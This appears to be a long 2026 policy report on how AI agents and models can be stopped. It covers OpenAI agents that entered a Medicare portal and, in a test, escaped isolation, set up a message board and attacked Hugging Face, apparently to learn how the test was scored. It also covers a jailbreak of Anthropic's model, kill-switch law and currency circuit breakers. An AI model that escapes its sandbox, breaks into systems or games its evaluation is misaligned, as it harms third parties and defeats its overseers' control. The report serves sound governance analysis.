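The break-in at Hugging Face was one of two incidents that summer involving agents from the US company OpenAI. In the other, early on 19 June Australian time, an agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the safeguards its public models usually have, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent retrieved some data that was not public. OpenAI reviewed the incident and found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information.

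OpenAI had set the task and supplied the model, so it could have stopped the agent on its own. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, could only have closed its portal or blocked the agent there. The agent might then have gone to another website, since it had turned to the Medicare portal after failing to get non-public data from a different Australian agency.

But neither organisation noticed at the time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament:

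| Australian date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent entered the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team recorded the incident after reviewing past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed an address meant for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff saw the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirmed the weakness in the portal | 88 |
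| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials learned of the breach | 92 |

The agent seems to have finished within about an hour, so by August there was nothing left to halt. An earlier warning would still have helped, because Services Australia could have repaired the portal before someone else found the same weakness.

Up to 54 days of the delay passed before OpenAI knew what had happened, and at least 29 days passed afterwards. The government plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report such incidents rapidly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A reporting duty could shorten the second period, but it would do little about the first unless it also led companies to watch their agents more closely.

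Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the incident's direct effects were minor but called it "completely unacceptable". OpenAI apologised for the breach and for its slow response. It is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

### The Hugging Face break-in in July 2026

In July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could attack software. It intended to isolate each agent from the internet and from the others. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents used an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face. The three investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks.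 They concluded that the agents were mainly looking for clues about how the test was scored.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to intervene. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. After an outage on 4 July, security staff rebuilt the affected system, erasing the board. The people leading that response did not understand the board's significance, and OpenAI resumed the tests. By 8 July the agents had set up another board.

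Hugging Face detected the intruding agents and removed them from its own systems, but when it announced the break-in on 16 July, it did not know whose they were. It could not control the four accounts the agents had used on other services, or stop the agents inside OpenAI's network, where they remained active. On 19 July, an alert in that network led OpenAI to start shutting down the tests. OpenAI linked the activity to the Hugging Face break-in the next day, and told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July.

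Hugging Face had seen the attack but could not identify its source, and OpenAI, which controlled the source, had not noticed the attack. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI learned of its models' role only after Hugging Face's announcement. Both companies have their headquarters in the United States, so borders cannot explain this delay.

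It is also unclear how much of the attack Hugging Face stopped. Its defence probably limited the damage, but the attack was already weakening for other reasons. Wijk and colleagues found that activity against the company had dropped significantly by the morning of 12 July. Many of the agents' runs had ended by then, including those of all the main coordinators the investigators had identified, and the attack had produced little that would help the agents cheat on the test.

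OpenAI later deactivated and encrypted the research model that had driven most of the attack, as OpenAI (2026) announced in an update to its first statement. This step, which only a model company can take, prevented anyone from starting another copy. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was harder to shut down because OpenAI released it to the public that month, and withdrawing it would have cut off ordinary customers.

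For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It also calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If that is right, 30 minutes would have been fast enough in July. In the Medicare case, the agent was active for about an hour, so the alert would have had to come near the start.

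### How far the comparison with currency trading holds

Each part of the Brazilian shopkeeper's agent has a rough counterpart in the currency market:

| Part of the agent | Nearest counterpart in currency trading | What a stop leaves running in both | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | A client who cancels an order | Purchases or trades already agreed | The user may not know what the agent is doing |
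| Model company | A prime broker | Activity through a second supplier | A prime broker is a party to every trade and takes the loss if its client cannot pay |
| Host | The data centre that runs an exchange | Activity on other computers | A user can restart an agent elsewhere in minutes; CME's currency futures were down for almost 11 hours |
| Seller's platform | A trading venue | Activity on other platforms | A platform may not know that a customer is an agent |
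| Payment | CLS and the banks that deliver the money | Obligations already agreed | Many harmful actions need no payment |

The comparison with foreign exchange works best for partial halts. When Hugging Face removed the intruders, they stayed active elsewhere, much as trading continued outside FXCM during the franc shock.

It works less well for detection, because agents produce no common signal like a price. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only by going back over billions of past runs. Automatic monitors help, but they miss a lot. When Anthropic tested one on 40 simulated attacks, running each ten times, it missed 20 of them in all ten runs and caught only eight in all ten, according to Axios.

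An agent is also harder to trace to its owner than a trade, which has a named party, even if only a prime broker. Hugging Face had a record of more than 17,000 of the intruders' actions and still could not tell who was running them. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* recommends standard IDs for agents and registries of models. An ID would have helped in July if it had stayed attached while the agents tried to get around their restrictions, but it would be little help in tracing someone who ran a downloaded model and left the ID out.

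Agents have no money to lose, so a loss limit cannot make them withdraw as it does a dealer. The nearest substitute is a cap on spending or computing time, and the attack on Hugging Face seems to have weakened because many runs ended. However, the agents pooled work from separate runs, and OpenAI launched more runs on 10 and 11 July. Capping each agent separately therefore has the same flaw as setting a prime broker's full credit limit on each of five venues, because the total can be many times what anyone intended. A single cap shared by all the agents in a test would avoid this, but it would also stop those that were following their instructions.

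Stopping agents one at a time is less useful because they can be copied. A new currency dealer needs capital, staff and credit lines, while a new agent needs a saved program and some computing time. In *Governing AI Agents*, Mohanty (2026) expects the barrier to deploying an agent to drop to near zero. More than 90% of the agents active on the message board at the height of the attack joined in quickly, so shutting down a few would probably have changed little, and OpenAI had to stop the tests that were creating them.

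Most agents also have no backer that must pay for their losses, as a prime broker must pay for its client's. When an agent causes harm, the model company may lose its reputation or be sued, but how much it would owe is unsettled. The ACM council's brief cites a case where an agent deleted a company's entire production database. The brief found no case law that determines whether the model provider, the company using the agent or the end user is responsible. The European think tank interface calls this the problem of "many hands", because several firms may have developed, adapted and deployed the same agent.

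Compensation can repair some of the harm from a bad trade, as it did for some clients after the franc shock, but it cannot make stolen data secret again, and a deleted database may be impossible to recover. The risk of permanent harm strengthens the case for stopping an agent early, even on weak evidence. But halting an agent halfway through a payment or a change to a database could cause damage of its own, as closing Herstatt between two payments did.

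In one respect, AI agents should be easier to stop than currency trading, because many of them depend on models from a few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A large currency dealer that withdraws cannot stop its rivals from quoting, but a model company can stop every agent that relies on its hosted model, wherever the user lives. If the largest few companies acted together, they could stop a large share of the world's agents, including many that businesses depend on, but they could not stop agents that run on downloaded models.

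A company must know that something is wrong before it can stop its agents. In July, OpenAI controlled the model, the tests and the research computers where the agents ran, which is more power than any institution has over the currency market. Yet it did not begin stopping the tests until eight days after the agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Gaps in disclosure and law

Regulators would find it hard to plan a halt without knowing where agents are running. The BIS survey gives them a rough idea of where currency trading takes place, but for agents, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found no clear answers even to basic questions, such as the domains in which people use them. The index gathers information on 30 widely used agent products, including their legal terms, safety features and user controls. A regulator could use it to find out which products have a stop function, but not how many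 copies of an agent were active in a particular country.

Companies have also been slow to disclose incidents. According to MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026), OpenAI had not reported an earlier breakout, in the spring, that led to a hack of Wikipedia in Germany. In September the company promised a framework for reporting attacks by escaped agents. US state attorneys general had already asked, in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), for its records of any earlier intrusions. Hugging Face reported its break-in to law enforcement, but The National (2026) could not establish whether anyone had told the White House or federal cybersecurity agencies.

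Existing international law offers some help when an agent causes harm abroad. In *Governing AI Agents Globally*, published by Just Security, the non-profit Partnership on AI says that governments arguably have a duty to take care when they allow companies to develop or deploy agents on their territory. This would include trying to prevent harm to companies and individuals in other countries, whether an agent malfunctions or someone misuses it. In the Medicare case, Australia could perhaps have argued that the United States had failed in this duty.

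Such a claim would face several obstacles. OpenAI's agent was not acting for the US government, and states are usually responsible only for harm they could have foreseen. No central body enforces international law, and political divisions often prevent the UN Security Council from acting. Companies' own human rights commitments are voluntary. The Partnership on AI's *AI Agents & Global Governance* also lists unclear liability and conflicting national rules among the remaining gaps. In the case of the Brazilian shopkeeper's agent, one country could order a company to keep records that another requires it to delete.

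The Partnership recommends better testing, systems for detecting failures, more transparency and effective remedies for people harmed by agents. Detection systems might have shortened both of OpenAI's delays. International claims take far too long to stop a running agent, and the Partnership concludes that enforcement depends on individual states and their legal systems.

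## National stop orders on AI and how far they reach

A government can exert control over AI agents by ordering a company to withdraw the model they run on. The US government did this in June 2026 under an export control law. Seven weeks later, the European Commission became able to use a power designed for AI models. A bill before the US Congress would create another such power.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

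On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak, and got the model to identify several software weaknesses and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

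At 5:21 p.m. in Washington on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the letter as an order to cut off access to two Anthropic models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it turned off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

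The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon possible. He also said that the government had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws.

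Anthropic's later tests support its view of the danger, though the company had an interest in the result. Every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including a small model of its own and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If those results are right, the withdrawal denied attackers very little of what they could have gained from the reported technique.

Anthropic then trained a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests, to stop the technique. It blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and to warn it promptly of significant jailbreaks.

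### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security, the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop chip sales to China. They suit an emergency because the department can send them without the public consultation that a new rule normally needs. Rozenshtein writes that this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

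The legal basis was uncertain. The letter cited a rule on military intelligence in specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the letter itself covered foreigners from every country. It also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that neither provision establishes that using a model is an export. When someone in Paris sends a question, the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on the company's servers, and the user receives only an answer. Regulators have treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

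The Commerce Department could reply that foreign laboratories can copy much of a model's ability by training their own model on huge numbers of its answers, a method called distillation. But under the department's own rules, potential access to a technology is not a release of it. Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that an answer might itself be a controlled export if it contained information needed to build a tool for cyberattacks. That would support blocking dangerous answers, but to justify banning all foreign users, the government would also have to show that the company's filters did not work.

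The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, much sooner than a court would normally rule on such a question. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many members doubted whether existing law covered it.

### What users outside the United States lost

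Three days after both models were released, foreign users lost access to them for almost three weeks. Most Fable 5 users could still get service, though of somewhat lower quality, by returning to an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, or switching to another company's model. An agent set up to use only Fable 5 would have stopped until someone changed its settings.

Security teams had more to lose, because Mythos 5 is, according to Anthropic, more effective than any other model at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic's AI models further strains alliances* (2026) reports that Anthropic had given 200 institutions in 15 countries access to an earlier version, Mythos Preview, to look for such weaknesses. The institutions presumably kept that access, since the order covered only the two newest models.

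Americans lost access to the same models on the same evening, but some American organisations got Mythos 5 back first, on 26 June. On 30 June, other partners in the United States and abroad were still waiting for the government's approval. Anthropic announced on 1 July that it had restored access to both models.

Foreign governments also had little say. The Next Web (2026) reported that European Union officials held talks with the White House about regaining access, because Anthropic could not restore it without Washington's permission. *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) reports that French and Dutch politicians from rival parties called for more European control over AI. In *The Anthropic episode*, the legal scholar Théodore Christakis disagreed with the more alarmed reactions and argued that nobody should read the order as a deliberate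 "kill switch" against Europe or any other ally. That seems right, since the order applied to all foreigners and ended up affecting Americans too. But it also means that a government can cut off allies it has no quarrel with, simply because a company cannot carry out a narrower order.

### How the legal powers compare

Export controls are an improvised way to stop a model. The bill in Congress, the EU's AI Act and China's rules for AI services deal with AI directly, but they differ in whom they cover and what has to happen before authorities can order a stop.

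| Power | Who can give the order, and to whom | Grounds | Speed | Where users lose the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls, as used in June 2026 | The Commerce Department, to a company it names | A national security concern | Immediate | Everywhere, if the company cannot tell foreigners from Americans |
| AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill | The Secretary of Homeland Security, to large companies | An incident has occurred | No fixed deadline, but an appeal does not delay the order | Everywhere, if the order is for a full shutdown |
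| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The European Commission, to any company with a general-purpose model on the EU market | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" | No fixed deadline | The EU |
| China's Interim Measures for generative AI | Chinese regulators, to services for the public in mainland China | A serious violation, or one the company refuses to correct | No fixed deadline | Mainland China |

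### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

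The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover an AI system if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices, and if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security would revise these definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that.

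A covered company would have to be able to stop its system from answering, cut off its users, suspend a single account, or shut the system down. When writing the detailed rules, the department would also consider milder steps, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its abilities, or moving dependent work to an earlier version. It would also have to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

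The Secretary could order a company to act only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill defines four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It behaves in a way its developer or operator did not intend, and at least ten people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million.
- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
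- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only the second kind of incident requires someone to have been harmed, so the department could sometimes act before any harm occurred. But it could not act merely because researchers had found a weakness. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", which is broader than the bill's wording. The bill would probably not have authorised the order against Anthropic, because Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak but no incident of these kinds had followed.

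The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in either. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test. Broadband Breakfast points out that OpenAI had also not released the research model that drove most of the attack. The department could argue that the test ended once the agents escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could reply that the exclusion still applied.

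The bill would give companies 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August, so if the breach met the bill's definitions, a report would have been due by 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI emailed the Australian agency. That report would have gone to the US government, and the bill does not require a company to tell a victim in another country.

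A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, and the Secretary would have five days to decide. If the Secretary gave no answer, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The order would stay in force during reconsideration, so a company might have to keep its system off for a week before getting any decision on a mistaken order.

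Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, after a hearing. A company that earned more than about $7.3 billion a year from its system would take in more than the maximum penalty each day it kept the system running. The largest companies might therefore obey for reasons other than the penalty, such as the Attorney General's power under the bill to take them to court.

### Article 93 of the EU's AI Act

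*Article 93* of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to ask a company to restrict the sale of a general-purpose AI model, withdraw it or recall it. General-purpose models, such as those behind the main chatbots, can perform many different tasks. The Commission may also ask a company to bring a model into line with the Act, or to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk to the EU. Withdrawal is more drastic, but the article requires only that it be necessary and appropriate, as any measure must be.

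Although the article calls these measures requests, a company that ignores one risks a fine. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. A daily penalty of $20 million under the American bill would reach a similar sum in about a month.

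The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company and make any resulting promises binding. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it order interim measures when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. These measures can include keeping a model off the market before formal proceedings begin. The Commission needs initial evidence that the company has broken the AI Act to order them, so it might be unable to use them against a dangerous model if the company had followed every rule. Before imposing a fine, it must give the company at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings.

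The European Commission explains that the Act applies to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A company that had to withdraw a model from that market would not have to stop serving people in Brazil or Japan. Companies can usually estimate a customer's location from an internet address or billing details, which is much easier than checking nationality. An EU order would therefore probably cause less disruption elsewhere than the American one did.

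Whether the Commission can act quickly depends partly on its staff. Its AI Office had 145 people in six teams, with 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission has proposed 38 more. A report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030, as described in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

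### China's rules

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Regulators can order a company to suspend a service if it commits a serious violation or refuses to correct a lesser one. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the national internet regulator can have other bodies block it. The James Madison Institute, an American think tank, says the Chinese government holds "veto power" over which AI products its citizens can use.

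These measures control what people in China can access. They do not cover a service that a Chinese company offers only to customers abroad, so China would need to use another power to stop such a service at a foreign government's request.

### What an order can miss

When one currency venue closes, many of its customers move to another, and an order to one model company can likewise send its users to a competitor. In June, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have turned to Kimi K2.7, which the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic did not affect. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that the United States cannot stop advanced AI from spreading through export controls. The controls could still slow the spread, because laboratories cannot distil a model they cannot use. France's advisory council on AI, the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, thinks Chinese laboratories almost certainly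 used distillation to catch up with American models to a large extent. But an interruption of less than three weeks would have delayed them only briefly.

Models that people can download are even harder to stop. The AI Kill Switch Act would cover companies that offer a system through a hosted service or something similar, so a company that only published its model as a file would probably not be covered. Under Article 93, the Commission could ask the publisher to recall the model, but the publisher could only take down its own download page.

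The American bill also leaves out smaller developers. A system that cost $90 million to develop would fall below its threshold, as would one that cost $2 billion but earned only $400 million last year. A new and very capable system might earn nothing in its first months, when its weaknesses are least well known. The cost threshold may also become less useful as computing gets cheaper. If the cost of reaching a given level of ability halved every year, a system that needs $300 million of computing today would need $75 million in two years. The department could lower the threshold in its annual revision, but the bill would then cover more companies.

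### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

A government can also accidentally switch off a service in a country where it has no authority. In July 2025 the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which the Russian oil company Rosneft owned just over 49%. The sanctions barred companies and people under EU jurisdiction from giving Nayara money or "economic resources". Within days Microsoft suspended Nayara's email, Teams messaging and other office software.

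Christakis (2025), in *When Governments Pull the Plug*, found no public evidence that the EU had told Microsoft to do this. The Commission's guidance counts services as economic resources, so Microsoft's European subsidiaries and staff would have risked breaking the sanctions by continuing service. A company with systems and staff in many countries may find it safest to stop everything first and work out later what the law allows.

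Nayara sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court, arguing that neither Indian nor American law required the suspension and that Microsoft was applying European law in India. The Indian government said it did not recognise unilateral sanctions. Microsoft restored the services shortly before a hearing and said it was discussing the matter with the EU. Nobody has published a licence or other document explaining why the services became lawful again, so the next company in Nayara's position has little to rely on.

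Christakis describes similar cases. In 2019 Adobe announced that it would withdraw its software from all of Venezuela because of a US order, then obtained a licence and restored it within weeks. Amsterdam Trade Bank was still solvent when it went bankrupt in 2022. The EU had not sanctioned the bank, but the United States and Britain had imposed sanctions on its Russian parent. Other banks then blocked Amsterdam Trade Bank's accounts, and many of its technology suppliers said they could no longer support it.

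A model company would face the same choice if one of its customers came under sanctions. Cutting off that customer's agents might comply with one country's law but breach a contract under another's. Nayara's staff could still telephone each other, but a company that had handed its ordering or accounts to agents might have nobody ready to take over. The Nayara case involved only one customer, but an order in June 2026 removed two models from everyone.

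### Whether states should have this power

A company that withdraws a popular model loses sales, perhaps to a competitor whose model is just as dangerous, so it has a reason to wait for stronger evidence than the public would want. A state can order several companies to stop on the same terms, so that none gains from another's caution. When Anthropic objected to the June order, it still said that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

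Critics of the June order objected largely to the lack of such a process. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the controls. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result an "arbitrary, post-hoc system" and voiced the suspicion that the administration wanted to punish the company. Nobody has proved that motive, but the government explained so little that outsiders could not rule it out.

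Mistaken stop orders are also harmful. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the R Street Institute, points out that all software, including AI models, has vulnerabilities that need repair. Anthropic says that no company can currently make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. If a single narrow jailbreak were enough for a recall, the government could justify withdrawing almost any model, including those that security teams use to find weaknesses before attackers do.

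A government that has used such a power once may not need to use it again. In June, the US government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). By early August, the administration had reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for the most advanced models but declined to publish it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. The James Madison Institute fears that a government with this much influence over a company's revenue could demand other concessions, including over what the company's models may say.

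*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes remedies in proportion to the problem. The June case supports this, since Anthropic eventually dealt with the jailbreak by adding a filter. If the government had temporarily blocked only the relevant cybersecurity tasks, most customers could have kept working while Anthropic built the filter. The milder steps in the AI Kill Switch Act would allow something similar, but only after an incident. A law would fit both June's jailbreak and July's break-in better than the export rules or the bill if it allowed small, temporary restrictions on early evidence and required stronger evidence for a full shutdown.

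### The US–China incident channel

No national order binds a host in a country that refuses to enforce it. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. If agents running on computers in China began attacking hospitals in Ohio, American officials could use the channel to warn the Chinese government and ask for help. That might avoid a delay like the one in July, when OpenAI and Hugging Face took days to connect the attack with its source.

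A channel does not give either government authority over companies in the other's territory. Chinese officials would have to find the host and order it to stop under Chinese law, and American officials would have to do the same if the agents were running in Ohio and the hospitals were in China. Unless the two governments also promise to act on each other's warnings, the one that receives a warning can decline to act because it considers the evidence too weak or would rather not reveal what its own companies are running.

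## Agreeing on a joint halt

A joint halt needs a stronger promise than the US–China incident channel does, because each body has to stop when the others do. Currency firms argued over such a promise after the Swiss franc shock of January 2015, but the market still has no joint halt.

### The argument over currency circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is an automatic pause that starts when a price moves too far. Drew Niv, then chief executive of FXCM, told Euromoney that the market "could have been functional if circuit breakers had existed at every level". Niv had his own reason to want them, because FXCM's halt had not protected it from its clients' debts.

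Glenn Stevens, who ran the rival broker Gain Capital, thought circuit breakers belonged on exchanges. An exchange's designated market makers must quote both buying and selling prices, so the exchange protects them with a pause. Banks have no such duty, and Stevens said each should decide how active to be based on its commercial needs. Trading in the euro against the franc had been shrinking, which gave banks little reason to stay. He added that nobody would call for circuit breakers after a jump in the rouble, because traders know it is a minor currency and avoid large positions in it.

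Stevens was right about the banks' duties, but his argument ignores clients with stop-loss orders, who could not withdraw as the banks did.

David Collins, who ran a trading business at the software company SuperDerivatives, doubted that anyone could enforce a global suspension. "How do you police that?" he asked. Niv accepted that it would be difficult because it would take a cross-border agreement on how and when to halt trading.

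The argument continued after Britain voted to leave the European Union in June 2016. In Euromoney's *Circuit breakers not the simple answer to extreme FX volatility*, Bill Goodbody of the exchange operator Bats supported circuit breakers, based on his company's experience in other markets. But he said there was no forum where a regulator or industry body could introduce them for currencies.

Steve Reilly, who worked at Gain Capital's trading platform GTX, replied that currency trading had coped well with the referendum. Spreads widened and prices jumped, but clients could trade throughout, and none had ever asked him for a circuit breaker. This is fair evidence that the market can absorb a large shock, but everyone knew the date of the referendum in advance. The Swiss National Bank gave no warning, and sterling also crashed without warning less than four months after the vote.

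David Mechner, head of the trading technology firm Pragma Securities, made the most detailed case against circuit breakers, pointing out that the currency market has no official price to trigger them. At 09:55:40 on the morning of the franc shock, for example, FXCM logged bids on the main electronic platforms ranging from 0.87 to 1.0001 francs per euro. A rule that halted trading after a 20% fall from 1.20, to 0.96, would have stopped some platforms but not others.

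Mechner also expected voluntary halts on some venues to make prices choppier, because everyone would turn to the venues that stayed open. Traders might rush to sell as the price neared the trigger, which would bring on the fall that the halt was meant to prevent. Companies would keep earning and owing foreign currency during a halt, with no way to exchange it. He wanted regulators to start with a public record of currency prices, which he considered necessary for any sensible circuit breaker.

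### What firms promise under the FX Global Code

The forum that Goodbody described as missing now partly exists. Central banks and private firms set up the Global Foreign Exchange Committee (GFXC) in May 2017 to maintain the voluntary FX Global Code. According to GFXC's *Minutes Global Foreign Exchange Committee Meeting* (2026), central bankers from the United States, the euro area, Britain, Japan, China, Singapore and Switzerland attended its June 2026 meeting, along with bankers, fund managers and a principal trading firm. The committee can bring together most of the people who would have to agree on a joint halt, but it has no power to order one.

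By that meeting, public registers held 1,549 statements of commitment to the Code, including 120 from Indonesia's newly added register. The number of firms is probably lower, because some appear on more than one register (GFXC, 2026). Signing creates no legal obligation. A firm declares that it has taken appropriate steps to follow the Code, but it decides which steps suit its size and business.

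Several principles in GFXC's *FX Global Code*, last updated in December 2024, deal with stopping or losing part of the market:

| Principle | What firms should have | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | An understanding with clients about what happens if an outside price source fails | A substitute price for the whole market |
| 27 | Controls on their own orders and quotes, such as kill switches | Any way to stop other firms |
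| 33 | Tested plans for losing a major platform or settlement service | Whether other platforms should pause too |
| 34 | Limits on message rates that could overload a platform, such as circuit breakers | Pauses triggered by price |
| 41 | Real-time control of credit and trading permissions | A way for one client's prime brokers to act together |

The Code therefore covers how a firm should stop itself and how it should cope when someone else stops, but it has no principle on stopping together.

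One of the Code's examples even supports Stevens's view of the banks. A client that trades only on one bank's platform can no longer manage its positions when the bank changes the prices and amounts it offers after an unexpected event. The Code presents the client's lack of another way to trade as the mistake, and the bank's decision to offer less as acceptable.

Another example shows that a cap can miss harm that builds up gradually. A small fund copies its prime broker's limits on open positions and daily payments. A fault in the fund's program then loses money steadily, and the fund may not survive, yet its positions never exceed the limits because their value keeps falling. An AI agent that does harm in many small steps could also stay under a spending cap.

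The Code would help central banks find out what is happening, which is one part of a joint halt. Firms must normally keep clients' trades confidential, but Principle 20 lets them disclose those trades to a central bank that asks for policy reasons. During a crash, a central bank could use this to learn which firms were selling and why, though it would have to ask them one at a time and the answers might arrive after the price had recovered.

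### The committees turn to AI

Currency firms have begun to use AI for some of their work. Parsons (2026) reported in *Next-gen FX* in November that banks were using Claude and other models to build bots that answer requests for quotes and analyse clients.

The Foreign Exchange Committee (2026), the New York group whose standard contracts govern much prime brokerage, discussed AI in April. Its members come from large banks, fund managers and trading firms, and from CME, CLS and LSEG. They noted that models needed much less human help than they had a year earlier, and they worried about models that change their own rules while in use. It is often hard to see why a model made a particular trade, which makes it hard to decide who is responsible for it.

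Members also worried that the industry relies on a small number of models. If ten dealers used the same model to judge when trading had become too risky, all ten might stop quoting at the same moment, even though nobody had ordered a halt. Something similar could happen if a company withdrew a model that several dealers depended on.

The New York members said that competitive pressure made it hard to slow the introduction of AI, even though oversight had not kept up. A bank that waits may lose business to faster competitors. The same pressure would discourage a venue from halting first in a crash.

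In June the Global Foreign Exchange Committee's new working group on technology, which has 25 contributors from 19 organisations, told the committee it had seen people moving from making trades to overseeing the systems that make them. In a separate discussion, speakers from a bank, a trading firm, a platform and a standards body agreed that a firm remains responsible for what its automated systems do. They wanted new safeguards covering a trade from beginning to end, but one speaker warned that detailed rules would soon be out of date.

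The committee will review the Code in 2027, and new technology is one of four topics it has identified so far. The others are dealers' trading ahead of expected client orders, standard disclosure forms, and how far smaller firms may adapt the Code. Lambert (2026), in *GFXC Officially Launches Latest FX Global Code Survey*, reported in August that the committee had begun asking market participants what else the review should cover. It planned to discuss the answers at its December meeting and publish a summary in early 2027.

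Neither committee's minutes record any discussion of a joint halt. The review would be a natural place to raise it. A modest first step would be a principle that each platform should say in advance whether it would pause after an extreme price move, and for how long. Firms would then at least know which platforms to expect to stay open.

### Two venues in a falling market

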